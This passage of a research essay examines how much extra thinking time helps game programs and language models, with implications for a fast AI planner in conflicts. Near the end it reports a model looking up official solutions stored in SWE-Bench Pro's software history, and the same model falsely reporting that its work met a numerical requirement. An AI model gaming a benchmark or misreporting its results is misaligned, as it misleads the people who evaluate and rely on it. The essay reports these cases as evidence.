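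Better judgement can replace a lot of search. Braun also trained a network one-thirteenth the size of the first to imitate it. With 100,000 searches, the smaller network reached a rating of 2,873, no better than the larger one with 1,000. The Stockfish developers found that version 14 needs about six times as long as version 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games, so extra time helped the older version less when both sides already had plenty.

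### How much do draws hide?

Part of the decline comes from the way Elo treats draws. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, H. G. Muller imagines a player who draws 90 percent of games, wins 9.9 percent and loses 0.1 percent. That player wins 99 of every 100 games that have a winner, but the Elo formula puts the player only 34 points ahead.

Similarly, in the 2021 tests, Stockfish 14 won about five games for every one it lost when it had two seconds a move and its opponent had one. With the same advantage, Fruit won fewer than four for every one it lost, although its rating gain was three times as large. Measured by the ratio of wins to losses, the extra second helped Stockfish, the stronger program, more.

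The gain from extra time also depends on the opening. Against Stockfish 17 with a fixed time, Stockfish 14 gained 64 points from having eight times as long when games began from balanced openings, and 118 points when they began from openings that give one side an advantage, which make draws rarer.

Draws don't explain the whole decline, though. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human 16–4. Zhang and Sandholm tested eight doublings of its thinking time, from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds, with 10,000 games for each. The copy with twice as long to think scored 56.4 percent in the first test and 52.3 percent in the last. Only 9 to 16 percent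 of the games were drawn, so the gain from extra time must really have shrunk. The gains from all eight doublings add up to about 240 Elo points, which means that a copy with 256 times as long to think would score roughly 80 percent.

The value of an improvement also depends on the opponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines may keep improving as computing grows by many orders of magnitude, but they can already beat any human. A further speedup would matter only against another engine. Even then, an opponent that needs only a draw can often get one with much less thinking, just as a country that only has to avoid defeat may not need to plan as well as its attacker.

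### Hex and the exchange of training for thinking

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no draws. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared 2,800 versions saved during training. At skill levels between beginner and perfect play, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of its games.

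Jones notes that a very simple contest gives the same result, possibly by coincidence. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, and one with 1,000 times as many wins 99.9 percent of the time. The contest resembles the earlier model of a planner choosing the best of many random plans. The best plan gets only slightly better each time the number of plans doubles, but where the better plan always wins, a slight improvement is enough.

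He also varied how much the programs searched while playing. With ten times more training, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. Since he found that each tenfold increase in training adds 500 Elo points, doubling the search adds about 128 points, which again gives close to a two-thirds chance of winning.

Extra thinking time stops helping once play is perfect. On the 9×9 board, Jones's best programs played as well as a program known to be perfect. The training needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size. If that trend continued, 1,000 times as much computing would extend perfect play by only three or four board sizes.

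In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that strength rose with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. Researchers have since looked for the same trade-off between training and thinking time in language models, where one substitutes for the other at different rates.

### Poker and hidden cards

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a player who always bets on strong hands and folds weak ones reveals how strong each hand is. A program therefore has to account for what the opponent might hold, what the opponent thinks the program holds, and how often to bluff. In the early 2010s, research groups competed mainly by building larger models of the game in advance. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that one such program, Claudico, entered by his group at Carnegie Mellon University, lost clearly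 to four top professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015.

Brown and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, then had their program pause during a hand to work out a more detailed strategy for the rest of it. The new program, Libratus, beat top professionals in 2017. Brown has said in talks that 20 seconds of thought improved play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He presumably extrapolated this figure, because a model that large would have been impractical. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes from a 2025 interview with Brown, gives a smaller figure for reasoning models, equivalent to making the model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger.

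These ratios compare some thought with almost none, so they provide little evidence about whether a program that already thinks for 20 seconds would gain much from 20,000. Obscuro's results suggest that gains shrink as thinking time increases in games with hidden information too.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero provided similar evidence in Go the same year. It was superhuman with search, but its network alone was much weaker. Speaking to Imbue (2023), Brown noted that developers were spending ever more on training language models while the computing used for each answer stayed fixed. He later helped create OpenAI's o1, which thought for seconds before answering. By 2026, his slides described systems that work for days or weeks.

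### Fast reactions in StarCraft and Dota

Real-time video games reward quick reactions as well as good plans. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight without taking turns, and professionals make more than 300 actions a minute. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in test matches in December 2018. According to Mein-MMO's *Google’s AI defeats professionals in Starcraft 2, but it has cheated*, the developers said AlphaStar won through better decisions, since it averaged only 280 actions a minute.

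Critics replied that AlphaStar's average hid short bursts. An analysis discussed in *Did AlphaStar just click faster* found that AlphaStar made over 1,000 actions a minute in five-second stretches, and over 1,500 for fractions of a second. A burst during a battle could save damaged units or surround an enemy. Human players also make many clicks that do nothing, which raises their average. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that a fair comparison would have to account for click accuracy and the game's camera. Humans have to move the camera around the map, but the early AlphaStar could see everything visible to its units at once. A version that had to use the camera lost to one of the same professionals in January 2019.

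That October, DeepMind (2019) reported that a new version of AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league, with a camera and stricter limits on its actions. DeepMind had agreed the limits with one of the professionals AlphaStar had beaten. The new version was strong without the most extreme bursts of actions, but DeepMind had also changed its training, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how much of the first victory came from speed.

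In 2018 OpenAI lengthened the reaction delay of OpenAI Five, its program for the team game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which is close to a human's. OpenAI saw no evidence that the program's play had changed. The next year, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions.

A commenter on the AI Impacts essay argued that people can click fast enough to match AlphaStar's moves but can't work out what to click in time. If so, quick thinking and quick reactions are hard to separate in such games. But both programs relied on learning alone, as Zhang and Sandholm note, and didn't search ahead during play. Their victories are therefore evidence about speed of play and training, not about using extra time to plan.

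### What games leave out

Real conflicts lack several things that make search work so well in games. The rules of chess are fixed, so an opponent can't add pieces to the board or move twice in a row. In a war, either side may do something the other had not considered possible, and a search can't examine a move that isn't in its tree.

A chess program also has a clear goal and can judge fairly well whether a position brings it closer. Governments, by contrast, often disagree about how to weigh territory against lives or the trust of an ally. Zhang and Sandholm's tests of Obscuro suggest how much poor judgement matters. When they replaced the program's method of judging positions with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, it scored only 18 percent against the normal version. This loss of about 262 points was larger than the gain from 256 times as much thinking time.

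Finally, a game program has a perfect simulator. Braun's network learned from 3.25 million games against itself in two and a half days, and the rules determined the exact result of every move. A planner could imagine 3.25 million naval blockades in the same time, but only its own assumptions would determine the result of each move.

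## How do language models' results change as they get more compute to think?

People give language models problems closer to a planner's than chess is, such as finding a fault in a program, advising a patient or breaking into a computer network, though the models lack a chess program's perfect simulator. Researchers can also control how much a model thinks before it answers, and count the tokens it uses. Language models' results are therefore some of the best evidence on how much extra thinking helps outside games.

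In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1's results improved consistently with more time spent thinking. A month earlier, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had found that the best way to use extra compute depends on how hard the question is. Choosing the method to suit the question was more than four times as compute-efficient as always generating many answers and keeping the best.

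Most developers now let users adjust how much their models think. *Exstill* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose effort setting goes up to 100. Increasing the setting from 25 to 100 raises the model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent and uses about 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Three ways to spend compute

A model can spend extra compute on serial thinking, parallel thinking, or a search with a checker. A checker tests whether each attempt succeeded, so the model can keep trying until one passes. The automatic tests that programmers write for their software are checkers.

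Extra attempts can help much more when a checker can identify right answers. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly on any one attempt, gives one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and otherwise gives scattered answers. With a checker, it would find a right answer 65 percent of the time in ten independent attempts and 99 percent of the time in 44. Without one, choosing the most common answer from a thousand attempts would almost always give that particular wrong answer, so the model would do better with a single attempt.

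In 2025, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much checkers help in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They tested nine models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, calendar planning and finding short routes. They ran each model five times per question and compared its average score with the score it would get if a perfect checker picked its best attempt. The checker helped every model on every task. On logic puzzles that require making a long list of conditions true at once, GPT-4o, which has no special training in reasoning, solved 13 percent on average and 35 percent with the checker. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 96 percent without the checker. A checker can only choose among the answers a model produces, and GPT-4o seldom produced a correct one.

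The checker seemed to help GPT-4o much more on a set of graduate-level science questions, raising its score from 48 to 74 percent. But each question has four answer options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76 percent of the time.

Balachandran and colleagues also found that more tokens didn't reliably mean better answers. On a 2025 mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about the same accuracy. Long answers were sometimes a sign that the model was having difficulty with the problem, much as chess players take longest over the positions they find hardest.

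### Budgets of millions of tokens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has studied much larger budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve leading models on seven sets of tasks, with budgets between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run. Saying 100 million tokens aloud would take a person almost a year of non-stop talking, although the count includes text the model reads as well as text it writes.

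The main experiment used three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of these runs it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. When a run grew too long for the model to handle, it replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

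FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, TerminalBench of jobs at a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software, and HealthBench of medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' criteria. The study also used Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions. This table compares results at the largest budget that other evaluations usually allow with results at the enlarged one:

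| Test | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Enlarged budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

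The last column adjusts for how much each budget grew. TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because its usual budget was already close to the enlarged one. HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it rests on twelve problems worth about 8 points each and the gain varied greatly between models.

Two further tests covered hacking. One had 71 short challenges, and the other was a single simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In both, the models always learned whether they had succeeded.

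McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's results as having levelled off if, at the end of the range, they were rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. In the network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest of the five had levelled off, probably because the later steps were beyond it. The newest had also levelled off, after completing most of the attack.

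On HealthBench, every model's results levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens when they had no feedback. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

Newer models also solved harder tasks, and on every test except HealthBench they were more consistent on the tasks they could solve. They needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six tests in this comparison. A better model therefore seems to gain more from extra time, which makes it harder for a weaker one to catch up by thinking longer.

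The study used one simple method throughout. A more elaborate one might have produced better results with the same number of tokens, so a model whose results levelled off in the study may not have reached its limit.

### Why equal gains cost ten times more

Graphs of these results usually put tokens on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 1 million to 10 million is the same as the distance from 10 million to 100 million. A straight line on such a graph means:

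score = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same b points. On FrontierMath, b was about 12 between 1 million and 10 million tokens. If this trend continued, gaining another 12 points would take 100 million tokens, and 12 more would take a billion. The models averaged 62.5 percent at 10 million tokens, so three more tenfold increases would bring them to about 98 percent, close to the maximum.

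The line looks discouraging for a person, but less so for a very fast mind. Suppose the first day of work on a set of problems earns 10 points, and each further 10 points requires ten times as much total work. A person would need 10 days to reach 20 points and 100 days to reach 30. A mind thinking 1,000 times faster would reach 30 points in about two and a half hours. But in the full 100 days it would reach only 60 points, twice the person's score, after doing 1,000 times as much thinking.

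A model's score can rise in a straight line with each tenfold increase in token budget because some tasks take far more work than others. If equal numbers of tasks need 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, each tenfold increase lets the model solve the same number of additional tasks. On any one of these tasks, the score stays at zero until the model finds the answer, then jumps to its maximum. A planner with a single urgent problem therefore gains a great deal from a speedup if it lets the model solve that problem in time, and nothing otherwise.

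### How much does feedback help?

The study's most useful comparison for strategy is between models that learned whether their answers were right and models that didn't. The gains in this table are the improvement from a model's first answer to the best result it reached by trying again:

| Test | Gain with feedback, in points | Gain without feedback | Runs without feedback that ended in repeated answers |
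|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | 98% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | 92% |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 | 100% |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | 66% |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | 94% |

Feedback clearly raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three tests, the difference could have been due to chance. Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam probably came from elimination, since a model told that its last answer was wrong can rule it out and try another. Runs on that test consisted largely of many short attempts. It took 12 or 13 attempts to get most of the benefit there, compared with three on FrontierMath and HealthBench.

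Without feedback, nearly all runs outside TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer, with much of its budget unused. A human planner who has convinced himself of a conclusion may do much the same, and more time won't help if he just reaches the same conclusion again.

Even the gains without feedback are overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most tests, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models tended to keep a correct solution once they had one. A small trial suggested that a model could pick out the best of its answers often enough to recover much of the loss on some tests.

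### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also tested serial against parallel thinking, by comparing a single run with ten runs that shared the same total budget:

| Test | Success with one run | Success with ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
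| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

The ten runs counted as a success if any one of them succeeded, so someone would still have to know which one to use. Scored this way, ten runs beat one long run on every test at the full budget. They gained a lot on medical questions and exam questions, where a model loses little by starting over. On the other three tests, a model has to build something up over many steps, and one long run did better until the budget was large enough to give each of the ten runs a reasonable length.

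Newer models gained less from splitting the work. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs than with one. This mildly supports the idea that serial thinking can do things that many parallel thinkers can't, at least for a mind good enough to use the extra length. But twelve problems are too few to be sure.

Parallel attempts do better than one long chain of reasoning when waiting time matters more than the amount of computing used, because they can all run at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested one model on 500 mathematics problems. A vote among parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster than a single longer chain, although the single chain used fewer tokens. A side with many ordinary machines could therefore get some of the benefit of a faster machine.

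### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Extra reasoning can also make models less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. In the simplest, the model is told it has an apple and an orange, then given some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent of the time after reasoning at length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest attempts to 30 percent on its longest.

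Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which predicted grades well. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are plausible predictors but were much less accurate. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. An intelligence analyst with a file of suggestive details and no record of past cases could easily make the same mistake.

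Some of these comparisons ranked several attempts at the same question by length, and an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. But Opus 4 also became less accurate on the fruit problem when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, so longer reasoning seems to have caused some of the decline. The effect depended on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 resisted the irrelevant statements fairly well, and models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests however long they reasoned.

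Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length directly. They cut two open models off after a set number of tokens, and if a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the better model's accuracy changed as follows:

| Tokens of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
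| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

The levelling off is much clearer than the decline, since the final drop is about half a problem in 60. In a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, the easiest needed 1,000 to 1,500 tokens and the hardest needed about 8,000.

Zhou and colleagues also report that, beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Their counts don't fit their accuracy figures. They list 61 harmful changes and 43 helpful ones from 8,000 tokens onwards, yet accuracy was higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. Their individual cases are more convincing. In one, the model found the correct answer to a counting problem, 220, then changed it to 198 while double-checking.

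Two papers estimate how much accuracy models lose by reasoning for too long. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), Guan, Li and colleagues cut off the reasoning of six open models at many points and had each model answer 16 times from every point. On average, 64 percent of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9 points below the peak. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), Caldarella, Talon and colleagues studied models that reason about images and found that stopping each model at its first correct answer would raise accuracy by up to 21 percent.

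Both figures exaggerate what better stopping could achieve. The researchers chose the best stopping point using the correct answers, which a model doesn't have. The highest of many noisy measurements is also partly luck. But Caldarella and colleagues have evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. Models abandoned correct answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, where they would more often guess right by accident. Simply making the models stop earlier saved tokens but didn't prevent the harmful changes.

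*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) explains mathematically, for a simplified model, why thinking for too long can make results worse. If training leaves a systematic error in the rule the model has learned, each further round of refinement amplifies it, so there is a best length of thought. Better training increases that length, and good enough training removes the limit. If real minds behave similarly, a speedup would most benefit a mind that already has good judgment.

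### Do the newest models still overthink?

Most of the clearest declines in performance with more thinking come from 2025 models or small open models. Results for newer models are more mixed. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer tasks at low and high effort. With high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 7.0 points higher, Claude Opus 5 showed no clear change, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 10.5 points lower. Each task had a 20-step limit, which may have put slower, more careful work at a disadvantage.

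With higher effort, a model can also fail tasks it solved before, even as it solves new ones. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on TerminalBench's 89 tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. The model had only one run at each setting, and further tests suggested that chance could explain such reversals. Users still can't be sure that a model will solve every task at higher effort that it would have solved at lower effort.

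The researchers also found that some apparent gains came from looking up the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the history stored with the software sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77 to 59 percent.

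More thinking also helps little when a model hasn't taken in the facts. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of careful looking, GPT-5.5's score rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 percent at nearly a hundred times the cost, and Claude Fable 5's didn't improve at 31 times the cost. The models had enough steps to reason, but they weren't getting the right evidence from the images.

The most encouraging recent result comes from a test that resembles rehearsing a plan in a faulty simulation. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, asked models to measure how a material conducts and stores heat, using a simulator that sometimes left out important physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. The simulator could fit the data almost perfectly and still give the wrong answer. For each property, the model had to state a range that it was 95 percent sure contained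 the true value. When physics was missing, the ranges were right this often:

| Model | Default effort | Best higher setting | Increase in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 97% | 13 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% | 32 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% | 13 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% | 6 times |

With more reasoning, Opus identified the missing physics in 92 percent of runs instead of 35 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 was already right 99 percent of the time at its default setting. It did slightly worse at maximum effort, but most of those runs hit a token limit, so the drop isn't good evidence of overthinking. Three older or smaller models didn't detectably improve at their highest settings. Another, Qwen3.8, wrote about as much by default as Opus did at maximum effort, but was right only 38 percent of the time.

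The test also let the models run up to four new experiments on the sample itself. GPT-6 Astra did well partly by heating the sample gently, because the simulator was accurate under those conditions. A planner who suspects that a war simulation is flawed has far fewer chances to compare it with a real war.

### Plans that nobody can check in advance

In the Institute's study, the tasks on which models kept improving with extra compute were mostly ones where the model could check whether an attempt had worked, such as by seeing whether a command runs or a stolen password opens an account. Some work in a conflict can be checked in a similar way, including breaking into networks, breaking codes and finding supply routes that meet a timetable. A fast mind could make thousands of attempts at such problems and keep whatever works.

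Mathematics is the extreme case, because software can check a finished proof line by line. When o1 came out, Noam Brown of OpenAI said he wanted later models to think for days or weeks, and that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would be worth the cost (*o1*, 2024). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He released it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

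No software can check whether an ultimatum will make an opponent back down. A planner can verify parts of a war plan, such as whether the fuel will last or the ships can arrive in time. It can also ask another model to criticise the rest, but that model may miss the same errors. Self-checking is unreliable even in programming. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, reported that its work met a numerical requirement. The work failed the external test for that requirement, while the low-effort attempt passed.

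With a reliable checker, a model may not need to think hard from the start. Sun and colleagues tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and switches to the highest only after a failed check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on TerminalBench from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut the cost by 17 percent. Part of the improvement came from having a second try. A government that sends the wrong ultimatum also finds out that it has failed, but only after the opponent has responded, so it can't start over with a better one.

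## Can more time make up for a weaker mind?

At a million times normal speed, a dog would get through a thousand years of thought in about nine hours. Vinge asked whether that time would add up to any human insight, and he clearly expected the answer to be no. A dog can't put a problem into words, write down half an answer or learn what other dogs worked out before it was born. The extra time would probably teach it a great deal about its surroundings, but it still wouldn't understand a human concept such as a mortgage.

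Vinge remarked, in a separate argument about immortality, that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He thought anyone who wanted to live forever would have to keep growing, until they had little in common with the person they once were. Few crises would last long enough for a fast mind to reach that point, since 3,000 years of thought take almost four months even at 10,000 times human speed. But repetition can start much sooner. In the AI Security Institute's study of token budgets, models that got no feedback usually ended up repeating the same answer with much of their budget unused.

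Vinge also argues for speed in the same essay. Natural selection works through animals living or dying. People can imagine what would happen instead, and Vinge wrote that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expected machines that run such simulations faster still to open an equally large gap. If he was right, a big enough difference in speed can look like a difference in kind. But people also remember what they have tried and choose what to try next, which natural selection can't do, so the comparison mixes speed with quality.

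### What notes and tools add

Bostrom's view is more favourable to the fast mind. *Superintelligence 5* explains that he distinguished a superintelligence's direct reach, what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, what it can do eventually. He thought his three forms of superintelligence differed in direct reach but not in indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others. A fast mind of human ability that couldn't solve a problem itself might still solve it by designing a mind that could.

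Extra time is more likely to make up for a weaker mind in people than in dogs, because people can store results outside their heads. Someone who can't hold a forty-step proof in mind can check it one step at a time and continue tomorrow from their notes. History gives this view some support, since people with brains much like ours went from stone tools to computers, largely by building on what earlier generations had learned. But that took billions of people and constant trial and error in the real world, so it doesn't show that one mind thinking alone could have done the same.

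In principle, a person who can take notes could even run a better mind than their own. A language model's work is a very long list of simple calculations, which a patient person could do with pencil and paper. Llama 3 8B, the small model from the speed comparison, needs about 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. At ten seconds per calculation, one token would take about 5,000 years. A mind a million times faster would still need almost two days per token, and about a century for a 20,000-token chain of reasoning, so this method is not much use when there is a deadline. The person would also need the finished model's parameters, and finding those is the hard part of building a better mind.

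A computer would remove most of the drudgery. Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Choosing what to try next is harder to hand over to a tool, and a mind that chooses badly can waste a lot of time. In the earlier planning model, knowing which two of ten responses mattered helped as much as a 1,600-fold speedup.

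### How much thinking replaces training?

Researchers can roughly estimate how much longer a language model has to think to do as well as one with more training. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compared several techniques and found, as a rule of thumb, that each could cut training compute about tenfold in return for 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. One technique, generating many answers and filtering out the bad ones, needed about 30 times as much. Jones's figure for Hex, 15 times as much search, falls in the same range.

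Ruiloba Portilla (2026) studied newer models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He was a fellow with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and he wanted to know whether someone could get around such a limit by letting a permitted model think for longer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens, while the best models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million. He estimates that making up for the tenfold difference in training takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more thinking, or a factor of 25, although those two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

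If either rate held for larger gaps, the cost would rise quickly:

| Difference in training | Extra tokens needed, at 14 times per factor of ten | At 25 times per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 times | 25 times |
| 100 times | 210 times | 630 times |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 times | 16,000 times |

On these figures, a speedup of 10,000 could make up for roughly a thousandfold difference in training. The time needed may increase a little less than the number of tokens, because less-trained models are usually smaller and therefore faster. If a model with a tenth of the training has about a third of the parameters, its top speed would be 1.8 times as high under Erdil's square-root rule. It would then need about eight times as long to produce 14 times as many tokens.

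Extra time probably stops making up for a weaker mind well before the last row of the table. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every half-year period he examined, and in most of them the run with the most tokens didn't get the best score. The number of tokens models can use before their scores level off has generally grown, but the gain from each extra token has shown no consistent trend.

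His graphs combine models from many developers, and the ones with more training may also have had better training methods, so the exchange rate is only approximate. Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. Each has three effort settings, and the larger one had nine times as much training. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service work, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because it could already handle most of the tasks. The larger model's advantage in gain per token tended to be greatest on the harder tests, so giving both minds more time on a hard problem may widen the gap between them.

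### Does a longer task just take more work?

A dispute about the price of AI agents raises a similar question. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half the time, have grown quickly, but so has the compute that models use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the newest models were setting records partly because people were spending more on them for each hour of human work they replaced.

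Ord used a METR chart that plots the length of task each model can manage against the money spent. For people the line is straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. A model's line rises steeply and then flattens. On each model's line, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the cost per hour of human work is lowest, and a saturation point, where spending 10 percent more lengthens the task by only 1 percent.

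GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The total cost rose from about $10 to $240, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord found moderate evidence of rising hourly costs, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

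Greenblatt (2026) replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He argued that larger tasks take more work whoever does them, so a rising cost isn't a bad sign if it stays the same fraction of what a person would charge. He expected that doubling a model's compute would at first let it handle tasks twice as long, as doubling the time does for a person, but that the gains would later level off. More capable models follow this human pattern for longer, and he suspected that most progress in 2025 came from this. His graphs illustrate the idea with made-up data, so they aren't evidence for it.

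In the comments, Ord pointed out that task length grows more than proportionally with compute in METR's early curves, and for some models it seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute or faster. Greenblatt answered that the curves show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early. An agent that saves part of its work for the end looks worse on a small budget than it would if it had planned for one. Ord agreed that this was a good point. It weakens his cost estimates, which depend on reading the right budget for each task length from those curves.

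They disagree about how developers have been making progress, but both expect any one model to level off. How much a speedup is worth depends on where the model is on its curve. Suppose task length grows as thinking time raised to a power k. A thousand times as much thinking then has these effects:

| k | Where it might apply | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, and models on tasks well within their ability | 1,000 times |
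| ⅓ | Greenblatt's example for some easily checked work beyond that | 10 times |
| ⅒ | Ord's saturation point | 2 times |

Even the last row is too optimistic if the curve keeps flattening. A fast but weak mind would quickly finish the work it could already do and then gain very little from more time, while a better mind running at ordinary speed might still be in the first row.

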